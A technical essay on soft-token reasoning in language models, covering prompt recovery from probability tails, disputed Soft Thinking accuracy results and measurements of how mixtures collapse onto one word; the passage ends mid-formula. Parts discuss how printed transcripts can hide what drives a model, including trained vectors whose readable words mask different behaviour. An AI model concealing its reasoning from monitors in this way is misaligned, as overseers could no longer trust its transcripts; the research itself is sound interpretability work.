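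The toy model's scores were 2 for "left", 1 for "right" and −3 for "stop", so the log ratios of "left" and "right" to "stop" are 5 and 4. If the hidden state is (a, b), the output layer gives two equations:

2a + b = 5

a + 2b = 4

The only solution is (2, 1), the original hidden state. In a model with D dimensions, D + 1 probabilities are enough to recover the hidden state, and they can belong to almost any tokens. Someone without the output layer can still recover it up to an unknown linear transformation. In practice, Nazir and colleagues used 100 extra tokens and picked them at random, probably because some tokens at the start of the vocabulary have nearly redundant vectors.

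For QwQ-32B, 5,121 probabilities would determine all 5,120 numbers in the hidden state. Nearly all of those probabilities would have to come from the tail, since the top 15 provide only 14 equations.

Averaging the embeddings doesn't necessarily destroy this information. If a model uses the same table for its embeddings and its output layer, as the toy model does, different hidden states always produce different untrimmed soft tokens. The soft token is then the gradient of log Σ exp(wₖ · h), where wₖ is the vector for token k and h is the hidden state. This function is strictly convex as long as the embeddings don't all lie in one hyperplane, so its gradient is never the same at two points. Many other distributions may average to the same vector, but the model can't produce them from any hidden state. This guarantee doesn't extend to models with separate tables.

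Experiments on recovering hidden prompts show that the tail holds specific information about earlier text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to reconstruct a prompt from a single next-token distribution of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B. On prompts similar to its training data, it recovered 27% exactly, and its reconstructions scored 78 out of 100 for overlap with the original tokens. Its wrong reconstructions often kept the prompt's structure. For example, it turned a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out into one about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

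In another test, Morris and colleagues replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym, then compared the next-token distributions much later in the text with and without the change. The difference could fall to zero on a standard measure that depends mainly on the most likely tokens. But differences remained when they compared the probabilities bit by bit at 16-bit precision, because the synonym barely affected the most likely words but still changed the small probabilities.

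Nazir and colleagues later raised the rate of exact recovery for the chat version of Llama 2 from 23% to 51%, and from 17% to 60% on a separate set of programming prompts. Most of the improvement came from using the distributions at up to 64 consecutive steps. With only one step, their method recovered 24% of the prompts in the first set, about the same as the earlier 23%. Some details of a prompt affect the probabilities only later in the output, so a sequence of distributions reveals more about the prompt than any one of them.

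The experiments show that a distribution can hold detailed information about the prompt that is absent from its most probable words. A model that reasons in soft tokens doesn't need to recover its prompt this way, since it can already access the earlier text through attention, but a distribution could also hold an intermediate result or a decision. The experiments don't show that a model uses such information when it receives a soft token. The researchers trained separate models to reconstruct the prompts, and those models used the probabilities themselves rather than an average of embeddings.

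### How trimming and rounding remove the tail

Morris and colleagues also tried keeping only the most probable tokens, and their method worked poorly until they had restored almost the whole distribution. The failure was partly due to the method, so it doesn't show that trimming is a strong defence. Their reconstruction model had been trained on full distributions and worked poorly when some probabilities were missing. Llama 2 7B's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so by Nazir and colleagues' theorem, 4,097 of the model's 32,000 probabilities can hold as much information about that state as all of them.

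Soft Thinking trims much further, and the counting argument does apply there. At most 15 tokens remain, so their weights give at most 14 equations for 5,120 unknowns. The identities of the tokens add some information, but nowhere near enough to determine the hidden state. The tail affects the soft token only by slightly changing where the cut falls. The model can still use attention to draw on what its layers computed at that position, but that information no longer passes through the soft token.

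Rounding removes much less. Models often store vectors in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. Giving a token one millionth of the weight changes each coordinate by roughly a millionth of its size, and rounding hides nearly all of these changes. But a coordinate close to a rounding boundary can still round to a different value, and with 5,120 coordinates about one will. A token with much less weight than a millionth usually doesn't change the stored vector on its own, but thousands of them together can, so rounding obscures the tail of low-weight tokens without removing it entirely.

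### How much each kind of input could carry

The next table gives upper limits on the information that one step could carry in a model the size of QwQ-32B. These are rough calculations from the vocabulary and vector sizes, not published measurements. Each limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible inputs or printouts.

| Input or printout | Calculation | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
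| One sampled token, or one word of a top-1 transcript | log₂ 150,000 | about 17 |
| Top three tokens, with weights in whole percentages | 49 for the tokens, 17 for the weights | about 66 |
| Mixture of 15 tokens with 8-bit weights | 218 for the tokens, 112 for 14 free weights | about 330 |
| Any vector of 5,120 numbers at 16 bits each | 5,120 × 16 | about 82,000 |

The mixture has only 14 free weights because the last one follows from the others. Trimming to 15 tokens makes the limit about 250 times lower than for an unrestricted vector. The mixture can still carry up to nearly 20 times as much information as a sampled token, so a top-1 transcript can record only about 5% of that maximum.

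Models probably use far less than these limits allow. At many steps one token has nearly all the weight, and experiments on pretrained models suggest that these models make little use of the other tokens. But even a low limit wouldn't guarantee safety, because in the invoice example one bit from the tail is enough to determine whether the model skips its check of the bank details.

### Vectors that read as one thing and do another

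Researchers had encountered misleading printouts before soft tokens existed. In prompt tuning, developers leave a language model unchanged and train a short sequence of vectors to place next to its input, so that the model performs a particular task. These vectors can lie anywhere in the embedding space. A common way to read them is to replace each one with the word whose embedding has the largest dot product with it.

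In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that this reading can be almost arbitrary. They trained vectors for five text-classification tasks with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The training objective rewarded accuracy on the task and penalised distance from the embeddings of a chosen text. They used 62 such texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. On average, the words nearest to the trained vectors matched the chosen text with a score of about 94 out of 100, while accuracy fell by less than 2% relative to vectors trained without the penalty.

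One set of vectors sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated the sentiment of film reviews, although its nearest words formed a line of computer code. Vectors whose nearest words correctly described their task did no better than vectors whose nearest words were irrelevant to it. The loss of accuracy shrank with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short texts were harder to match, and the overlap score stayed below 60 for texts of four tokens.

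Khashabi and colleagues explain the result geometrically. Every word is the best match for a region of the embedding space, and each region contains infinitely many vectors. The vectors enter the network before its first layer, so a deep network can turn small differences between them into large differences in behaviour. Training can therefore search within a region for a vector that produces the desired behaviour without changing the printed word. They warn that a company selling a tool for ranking job applicants could use this to hide discrimination, by showing customers a harmless description of the prompt.

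A top-1 transcript has the same weakness, because it prints "approve" for every mixture in which "approve" has the most weight. But Khashabi and colleagues used training to search for vectors that behaved this way, and Soft Thinking does no such search. Its weights come from a model that learned to predict the next word in ordinary text, and that training didn't reward the model for using small weights to influence its later reasoning. The layers may still respond to an unfamiliar mixture in unexpected ways, but there's no reason to expect the unprinted words to carry a systematic message. A log of the words and their weights can also record an untrained mixture in full, whereas the nearest word to a freely trained vector is only an approximation.

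That reassurance weakens once developers train a model to reason in soft tokens. Khashabi and colleagues point out that searching over word probabilities is much like searching over embeddings, because each distribution over words gives a weighted combination of their embeddings. They did not test vectors confined to the convex hull of the word embeddings, and that limit may leave less room for hidden behaviour. But training that rewards only the final answer can adjust the smaller weights in any way that helps without changing which word has the largest weight, so the transcript stays the same.

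## Experiments on which part of the mixture pretrained models use

Researchers can test whether a pretrained model responds to the smaller weights in a soft token by running the same step twice, once with the full mixture and once with only its top word, and comparing what the model predicts next. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs are Single-Threaded Reasoners* after they found that Soft Thinking made their models less accurate. *The Illusion of Superposition?*, by Michael Rizvi-Martel and two colleagues, reports similar tests and also studies two kinds of trained Coconut model.

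### Does Soft Thinking make models more accurate?

Wu and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' software to run three 32-billion-parameter models on eight maths, science and programming benchmarks. QwQ-32B averaged 80.1% with Soft Thinking and 82.4% with ordinary sampling. The gap was wider for Skywork-OR1-32B (79.2% against 83.0%) and for a DeepSeek model (71.5% against 78.5%). Programming scores dropped most with Soft Thinking, from 57.4% to 44.8% for the DeepSeek model on LiveCodeBench and from 97.0% to 85.4% for Skywork on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Skywork's two scores were within two points of each other on each of the four maths sets.

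Zhang and colleagues had reported gains for two of these models. The table averages the six benchmarks that both teams used.

| Model | Team | Ordinary sampling | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Zhang and colleagues | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Wu and colleagues | 82.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek 32B | Zhang and colleagues | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek 32B | Wu and colleagues | 79.5% | 72.1% |

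The teams' scores for ordinary sampling differ by less than half a point, so the disagreement comes from the soft-token runs. Cold Stop probably explains much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues describe a version of Soft Thinking that stops reasoning only when the end-of-reasoning marker becomes the most probable token. With it, QwQ-32B scored 76.7% on AIME 2024 and 57.7% on LiveCodeBench, both within four points of Zhang and colleagues' scores with Cold Stop off. Zhang and colleagues' tuning of Cold Stop probably widened the gap further.

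Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not reproduce the gain, even with Cold Stop. On AIME 2024, their QwQ-32B scored 77.3% with ordinary text and 75.8% or 76.3% with soft tokens, depending on the Cold Stop threshold. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 97.1% with ordinary text and 96.8% with soft tokens. They call their numbers similar to the original ones and suggest that numerical precision explains the differences. But Zhang and colleagues had reported 83.3% with soft tokens on AIME 2024, about seven points higher, and that difference accounts for the entire disputed gain.

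Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Cold Stop on ordinary text, the comparison missing from the original study. Neither accuracy on AIME 2024 nor the average length of 13,445 tokens changed. Cold Stop apparently never triggered, so this run can't show whether early stopping would help ordinary text.

The most favourable independent results come from Xu and colleagues, who used Soft Thinking with Cold Stop as a baseline for ThinkRouter. On maths and science, Soft Thinking beat ordinary sampling by 10.5, 5.2 and 7.1 points on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it scored 1.9 points lower than ordinary sampling and halved the length of the output. On programming, its scores ranged from 3.0 points below ordinary sampling to 1.7 above. Two of the three maths and science benchmarks had only 20 problems each, because the team had set ten aside for tuning.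 On the 8-billion-parameter model, choosing the most probable token at every step scored 76.3%, against 74.3% for Soft Thinking.

Most comparisons by teams with rival methods went against Soft Thinking, as did most tests of Direct Mixture. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), a paper on training models with soft tokens, describes the gains as contested. Together, the results suggest that soft tokens lower accuracy when nothing stops the model from repeating itself. With a stopping rule, the outcome depends on the model and the benchmark. Accuracy alone does not show that these models explore several lines of reasoning at once.

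### Comparing a soft token with its two leading words

Wu and colleagues recorded nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. At soft steps, they ran the model with the full soft token, with its top token alone and with the runner-up alone. They then measured how far apart the resulting predictions were using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

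JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log(Q(k)/M(k))

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. It reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69 with natural logarithms, when no word has positive probability in both.

The divergence between predictions from the soft token and from its top token was close to zero at most steps. The divergence between predictions from the soft token and from the second-ranked token was often close to the maximum. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model mostly follows the top token, which is why they call language models "single-threaded".

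One example begins with "Okay", and the next soft token was a mixture of 56% "so" and 44% "let". If the model had followed both words in proportion to their weights, words that usually follow "let", such as "me", should have received much of that 44%. Instead, "I", which fits after "so", got 90% of the probability, and "me" got less than one in a million.

That is a striking result for a word with 44% of the input, but it is only one example. The averages over a million steps are less informative than they look, because most soft tokens put nearly all their weight on one word. At those steps the mixture is almost the same vector as the top word's embedding, so the predictions must agree, however the model would handle a mixture with its weight spread over several words. The predictions diverge widely from the runner-up's for the same reason, since the runner-up has very little weight in the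 mixture.

### A 60/40 mixture, layer by layer

To test mixtures in which the second token had a substantial share, Wu and colleagues chose steps where the top two tokens led to clearly different predictions. They replaced the model's mixture weights with 60% for the top token and 40% for the second. They again ran the model with the mixture and with each token alone, and applied the logit lens at every layer. If the top ten words at a layer in the mixture's run included all of the top five from a token's own run, they counted that token's line of thought as fully present at that layer.

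Both lines of thought became more visible over the first two or three layers. After that, the top token's share kept rising until it reached 100%, while the runner-up's share declined but never reached zero, because the two tokens have some likely continuations in common. QwQ-32B has 64 layers, so it seems to process both words only briefly before continuing with one.

This is the best evidence in either study that a pretrained model discards the second word even when that word makes up a large part of the input. But the word with 60% of the weight was also the one to which the model already gave a higher probability, so either the mixture weights or the context might explain the result. Giving 60% to the runner-up would separate the two explanations. The test also covers only the prediction at the position of the mixture. The keys and values that the early layers stored there may still contain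 traces of the second word, and later steps can use them through attention.

### Greedy text and gradual drift

If the model follows the top word at every step, Soft Thinking should behave much like greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Wu and colleagues compared the top-1 transcripts of Soft Thinking with greedy text for the same problems using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. The soft transcripts were much closer to the greedy text than ordinary sampled text was. The researchers call this the "Greedy Pitfall" and blame it for the loss of accuracy, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive.

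The accuracy scores only partly support that explanation. The DeepSeek model averaged 71.6% with greedy decoding and 71.5% with Soft Thinking, both far below its average with sampling. But QwQ-32B averaged 82.6% with greedy decoding, slightly more than with sampling and 2.5 points more than with Soft Thinking. Something else about the mixtures must have lowered its score with Soft Thinking, perhaps the repetition that Cold Stop was meant to prevent.

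Wu and colleagues also found that the transcripts' overlap with the greedy text fell steadily as they compared longer openings, from the first 32 tokens up to the first 1,024. They attribute this to occasional steps where the rest of the mixture changes what the model does next. Even if the smaller weights changed the top word at only one step in a thousand, a transcript would have a 63% chance of leaving the greedy text within 1,000 steps, and would almost certainly leave it within the roughly 10,000 steps QwQ-32B takes to solve an AIME problem.

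A transcript that differs from greedy text isn't necessarily misleading. Once the model has switched to a different line of reasoning, the later top words describe it, and a reader can follow it. But the transcript omits the cause of the switch. If a 30% share of "alternatively" tipped the next prediction, the reader would see only the higher-ranked word, followed by an unexplained change of direction. One could test how much this omission matters by giving the transcript back to the model as ordinary text and checking whether it reaches the same answer.

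### Adding noise to the weights

Wu and colleagues tried to fix Soft Thinking by making the weights random. They wanted the weights to reflect the model's original probabilities without all falling on one token. They first drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which Mixture of Inputs uses as its prior. When the distribution's parameters were small, almost all the weight went to a single token. Larger parameters kept the weights close to the original probabilities but added little randomness.

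The Gumbel-Softmax trick worked better. For each token i with probability pᵢ, the software draws a random number gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail on the right. The new weight is

yᵢ = exp((gᵢ + log pᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((gₖ + log pₖ)/τ)

The sum runs over all tokens k, and the temperature τ controls how evenly the weight is spread. Wu and colleagues set τ to 0.5.

The three words in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their random draws are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives −0.31, 0.30 and −2.60. Dividing by 0.5 and applying the softmax gives weights of about 23%, 77% and 0.2%, so the second word dominates the input even though the model assigned the first word twice the probability.

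With the Gumbel distribution, the chance that a word ends up with the largest weight is exactly its original probability, in this case 60%, 30% or 10%. The leading word of each mixture is therefore an ordinary random sample, and the method differs from ordinary sampling only in the weight left over for the other words. The table shows the average scores on all eight benchmarks.

| Model | Greedy | Sampling | Soft Thinking | With Dirichlet noise | With Gumbel noise |
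|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 71.6% | 78.5% | 71.5% | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.8% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.1% | 84.6% |

Most of the improvement over plain Soft Thinking probably comes from restoring ordinary randomness. The advantage over sampling is smaller, between 1.0 and 1.7 points, but it is more relevant to reading soft tokens because it suggests that the leftover words help. The evidence for this is modest, partly because Wu and colleagues tried several temperatures and kept one that performed well. Much of the average gain also comes from GPQA Diamond, where QwQ-32B and Skywork each gained about five points, or ten of its 198 questions. This accounts for half of QwQ-32B's average gain and more than a third of Skywork's.

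In another test, Wu and colleagues gave four small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, up to 32 attempts at each MATH500 problem. The models solved more problems at least once with Gumbel noise than with ordinary sampling. The researchers took this as a sign that the method would suit reinforcement learning, and Zheng and colleagues later used the same noise to train models.

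In plain Soft Thinking, the weights are the model's own probabilities after adjustment for temperature and trimming, so a weight of 77% indicates confidence. With Gumbel noise, a word to which the model gave a low probability may receive the same 77% weight. The weights still record exactly what went into the next step, but a reader also needs the original probabilities to judge the model's confidence.

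The noise also makes the top word capture more of the input at many uncertain steps. When two words are equally likely, plain Soft Thinking gives each half the weight. With Gumbel noise at a temperature of 0.5, one of them gets more than 90% of the weight in half of all draws. The best-performing version of Soft Thinking is therefore often closer to ordinary text than plain Soft Thinking is.

### Swapping one soft token for its top word

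Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested mixtures in QwQ-32B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen2-1.5B, a small model without special reasoning training. They first had each model solve problems with soft tokens and, separately, with greedy text. Every 50 steps, they applied the logit lens at five layers, evenly spaced from bottom to top, and calculated the entropy of the resulting distributions. If a model kept several options open, its entropy should have stayed higher with soft tokens than with greedy text. The two entropy profiles were almost identical, and both fell to near zero at the last layer.

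Two separately generated solutions can differ in content, so the researchers also changed one token at a time. During a soft-token solution, they ran a step once with its soft token and once with only the top word, keeping all earlier soft tokens. The hidden states in the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

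They also compared the logit-lens distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. On MATH500, the divergence fell to about 0.0001 in QwQ-32B's middle layers. It was largest at the first and last layers, where it was at most about 0.1. The last layer matters most for behaviour because it determines the next token. A divergence of 0.1 there is roughly the difference between giving a word a probability of 90% and giving it 72%, which is not negligible.

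The average similarity is high mostly because there was little mixing. The weights in QwQ-32B's soft tokens had a mean entropy of 0.18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the same as a split of about 95.5% to 4.5% between two words. The standard deviation was 0.34 nats, nearly twice the mean, so most steps probably had even less mixing and a minority had much more. For example, the mean would also be 0.18 nats if 74% of steps put all their weight on one word and 26% split it evenly between two. The one-word steps would then have a similarity of exactly 1, so the even splits would have to average 0.985 for the overall average to be 0.996.

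Even 0.985 is a high similarity, but the second word may still have an effect. Hidden states in large language models often share a few very large coordinates, which can bring the cosine similarity of unrelated states close to 1. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared their divergences with the divergence from a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, but almost any sensible prediction would have a much smaller divergence than that. Wu and colleagues' comparison with the runner-up is better because it shows how much the prediction would change if the model followed the other word.

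Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave equal weights to the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens to rule out uneven weights as the explanation. The middle layers still looked almost the same as with the top word alone. Equal weights don't mark any word as the top one, so the layers must have favoured it because of the context, unless the logit lens at those layers is insensitive to the current word.

The accuracy results suggest that the second possibility is at least partly right. With equal weights on three tokens, QwQ-32B still solved 94.0% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 97.1% for ordinary text, but it needed about 25% more tokens. Zhang and colleagues had found that equal weights on five tokens reduced its accuracy on AIME 2024 to 6.7%. Since equal weights can ruin the model's reasoning, a measure that shows almost no difference when they are used is too coarse to show that the smaller weights have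 no effect.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found that when the model was uncertain, the competing tokens were mostly prepositions or punctuation marks rather than the key objects in a problem. If that is typical, a top-1 transcript usually leaves out only alternative wordings. However, the examples come from five selected problems, and the probing runs stopped after 2,048 tokens. Correct AIME solutions are about five times as long, so the runs may have missed later points where the model chose between approaches.

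Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also fed even mixtures of randomly chosen tokens to Pythia-1B, a small open model with publicly released copies from many stages of training. In the finished model, the entropy of the logit-lens distribution dropped sharply in the last layers, however many tokens were in the mixture. In a version with random parameters it stayed near the maximum, and across the saved copies it declined gradually as training went on. The researchers conclude that training on next-word prediction teaches a model to commit to one token. However, low entropy at the last layer shows only that the model made a confident prediction of the next word, and it could have used several of the words in its input to do so.

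### Fine-tuned Coconut models that don't need their latent steps

Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's hidden states as a search through several options at once. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this interpretation on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles designed for Coconut. Each puzzle lists made-up facts, such as "Every dax is a wug", and asks which of two categories a named individual belongs to. The solver has to follow a chain of facts through a network with many dead ends.

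The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. To see whether the models needed their latent steps, they deleted the steps and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut without latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
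| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Removing the latent steps lowered the score by at most one point. Logit lens results for GPT-2 were consistent with this. When the model reasoned in text, the next category in the chain ranked highest at the early steps, and the final answer ranked highest only at the end. In the Coconut version, the final answer ranked highest from the first latent step onwards. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer that the model had learned to find the answer in a single pass over the question and then carried it through the latent steps.

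The latent steps may still matter for a few puzzles. On 17 of 500 test puzzles, the Coconut model was right with its latent steps and wrong without them. At those steps, it assigned the answer a probability of only about 25% to 35%, so the answer was apparently not determined in advance.

The logit lens decoded a sensible word at every one of Coconut's latent steps, and the word matched the model's answer. Deleting those steps left almost every answer unchanged, so the decoded words described the model's conclusion rather than the reasoning that produced it. Coconut's states are not mixtures of word embeddings, but soft tokens could be misread in the same way.

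### Small models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of real superposition only in small models they trained from scratch. These models had GPT-2's general design, a vocabulary of 40 symbols and between 2 and 12 layers, and they solved a simplified version of ProsQA. With two layers, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% when the researchers removed the latent steps. At the intermediate steps, the logit lens showed the highest probability on the correct next node and substantial probability on other neighbouring nodes. The pattern was similar when the researchers first trained the models on written reasoning.

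The 13.8% figure comes from one training run. Over three other runs, the two-layer models averaged 96.0% with latent steps and 30.9% without them. Deeper models depended less on the steps. Eight-layer models averaged 83.4% with them and 67.9% without them, and the logit lens again showed the final answer appearing early.

Width mattered more than depth when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues made models deeper and narrower while keeping the total size at about 15 million parameters. Accuracy fell from 96.0% with 2 layers and 768 dimensions to 72.4% with 12 layers and 320 dimensions. The 12-layer models scored 70.0% without latent steps, so they were hardly using those steps. One plausible reason is that a vector needs enough dimensions to keep several nodes distinct, and each puzzle in this set has about 28 nodes across its width.

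The training method may exaggerate the effect of removing the latent steps. The researchers trained these models to name the first node on the path after one latent step, the second after two, and so on. The number of latent steps therefore indicates how far along the path to go, and a model with no latent steps may fail partly because it lacks that information. The probability on neighbouring nodes could come from a model following several branches at once or from one that is uncertain which branch to take.

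Despite these doubts, the small models make it less likely that the Transformer architecture itself prevents superposition. Wu and colleagues had suspected both the architecture and training on next-word prediction. If a two-layer Transformer can keep several nodes in one state and needs that state to solve the task, QwQ-32B's behaviour probably results more from its training than from its architecture.

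### Why the top word is a good guide

For a pretrained model not trained on soft tokens, the top-1 transcript is probably a good guide to what the model does next. At most steps the top word has nearly all the weight. At the more uncertain steps that Wu and colleagues tested, the layers quickly favoured the top word over a runner-up with 40% of the weight. The other words do have some effect, since transcripts drift away from greedy text and large, evenly weighted mixtures can wreck a model's reasoning. But nothing in these experiments suggests that the words with smaller weights carry a separate line of thought.

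The transcript is reliable largely because the model makes little use of the rest of the mixture. This undercuts the original case for soft tokens, which was that a model could follow several paths of reasoning in a form people could still read. The more a model uses the other words, the less a reader can learn from its top words alone. The reassuring results for QwQ-32B therefore don't apply to a model trained to use the whole mixture.

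## Why mixtures collapse onto one word

Wu and colleagues suspected that both the Transformer architecture and its training make models follow a single word. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) measures the two effects separately and adds a third cause, the loop that turns each prediction into the next input. Any of the three alone can destroy a mixture.

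The collapse can be almost complete. Backour takes three words for things with distinct, obvious colours, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", and builds a vector that is half the first and a quarter each of the other two. The vector fills a gap in a prompt that asks for the thing's colour in one word. If the model preserved these proportions, it would give "red" a probability of 50%, and "green" and "blue" 25% each. Averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question, it gave "red" a probability of 99.5%.

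Backour then tried 325 mixtures of three colour words in two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Almost every mixture produced one nearly pure colour, and the answer switched abruptly from one colour to another as the proportions changed.

A log of the first mixture would overstate the alternatives, because half the printed weight belongs to words that barely affected the answer. Near a border, a small shift in the weights can change the answer completely, so a log that rounds the weights or leaves out the smaller ones would understate the alternatives and could hide what decided the answer.

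### How much of a mixture survives the layers

To find where the proportions are lost, Backour used mixtures of two words, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, and recorded the hidden state h(w) at several depths. The states for the two pure words are h(1) and h(0). The recovered mixture weight measures how far the mixture's state lies along the line between them:

α(w) = (h(w) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

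If h(0) is (0, 0), h(1) is (4, 0) and the mixture's state is (3, 2), the recovered weight is 12/16, or 0.75. If the layers preserved the mixture exactly, α(w) would equal w at every weight.

The CALIB score summarises the errors:

CALIB = 1 − (average of |α(w) − w|) / Z

The constant Z scales the score so that a model that preserves every mixture scores 1 and a model that jumps from one word to the other at w = 0.5 scores 0. If the tested weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the second model's average error is 0.25, so Z is 0.25. A score of 0.6 then means an average error of 0.1.

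The test set has 1,000 questions about seven properties, for example whether a mixture of "lava" and "fridge" is hot or cold. Backour kept a question only if the trained models gave the right answer a probability of at least 50% for each pure word. Each trained model also had five untrained copies with the same architecture but random parameters, so any distortion in the copies can't come from training.

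| Depth | Qwen3.5-4B, trained | Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | Gemma-4-E4B, trained | Gemma-4-E4B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.820 | 0.696 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| 25% | 0.507 | 0.873 | 0.385 | 0.860 |
| 50% | 0.464 | 0.824 | 0.539 | 0.825 |
| 75% | 0.391 | 0.774 | 0.461 | 0.790 |
| Final layer | 0.332 | 0.732 | 0.475 | 0.765 |

After one layer, the trained models scored no worse than the untrained copies, and the trained Qwen model scored better. The damage from training appeared in later layers. In Qwen it grew towards the output, while Gemma scored lowest a quarter of the way through its layers and then partly recovered. Later layers could hardly have restored proportions that had vanished entirely, so a low score at one layer means that the mixture's state has moved close to one word's state, though some trace of the other word may remain.

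The untrained copies distort mixtures too, and normalisation is probably one reason. Transformer layers typically rescale their input to a standard length before processing it, so the direction of a vector matters more than its length. If two embeddings are at right angles and one is twice as long as the other, their even average points only 30% of the way from the longer one to the shorter one.

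*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports such measurements for LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked positions. The researchers averaged the mask marker's embedding with a blend of the embeddings of the four most likely words. These two vectors were almost at right angles. Their average pointed about 60% of the way from the marker's direction to the blend's, and it was shorter than either vector at 99.4% of positions.

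### Larger models preserve less

Backour repeated the final-layer measurement on eight models.

| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.227 | 0.581 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

In both families, larger models preserved mixtures less accurately. When Z had a weight of 0.25, the recovered weight was off by about 9 percentage points in the smallest Qwen model and 22 in the largest, close to the 25-point error an abrupt switch would produce. Training accounts for most of the decline up to 9 billion parameters, since the gap between the scores of trained and untrained models grew from 0.19 to 0.48 over that range. From 9 to 27 billion, both scores fell by 0.12, so this part of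 the decline seems to come with the larger architecture.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same trend with a different method. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, they blended the hidden states that two prompts produced after the first layer, and measured how the output changed as the blend moved from one to the other. They used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models the output changed almost evenly, but in trained models it stayed near the first prompt's output, then jumped and stayed near the second's. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. They saw similar behaviour in several other model families but not in Gemma, whereas Backour's Gemma 4 models clearly lose their mixtures.

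Nobody has established what in training produces these flat stretches. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) considers whether models learn to correct small errors in their own hidden states or learn a more general robustness to disturbance. Either would be useful for ordinary text, but a model that removes small disturbances may also remove the minority word in a soft token.

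Collapse also depends on which words are mixed. When Janiak and colleagues blended states from prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output of a small Qwen2 model changed almost in a straight line. When they blended states from "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output jumped. The contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because those distinguish even similar prompts sharply. If soft tokens follow the small model's pattern, mixtures of near-synonyms survive best, and those are the alternatives a reader has least reason to care about. Backour's questions use pairs such as "whale" and "atom", which have opposite answers, so they probably show more collapse than a typical soft token would.

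Some mixtures of different things also change the answer gradually. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether a blend of "apples" and "bananas" was red. As the weight moved from one fruit to the other, the answer shifted smoothly between "yes" and "no". This is evidence that models don't always switch abruptly from one word to the other, although the answer may not change in proportion to the weights.

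Larger models can keep track of several alternatives in other settings. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that mixed worked examples of several tasks, such as addition with the answer in digits, English, French or Spanish. The models divided their probability among the correct answers to at least two of the tasks, and in larger models this division more closely matched the share of examples from each task. The alternatives in those prompts were separate pieces of text, so the models did not have to recover them from a single blended vector.

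We can't tell from low preservation whether soft tokens will help or harm accuracy, which Backour did not test. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, Soft Thinking raised accuracy on Qwen3.5-9B and sharply lowered it on Gemma-4-12B, although the two models have nearly the same CALIB score.

### What the softmax does to an average

Perfect layers would not solve the problem. Suppose that pure word A leads to output scores z_A, pure word B leads to z_B, and the layers turn a mixture into the exact average wz_A + (1 − w)z_B. The softmax exponentiates these scores, and exponentiating a sum gives a product. The probability of each next word y is therefore

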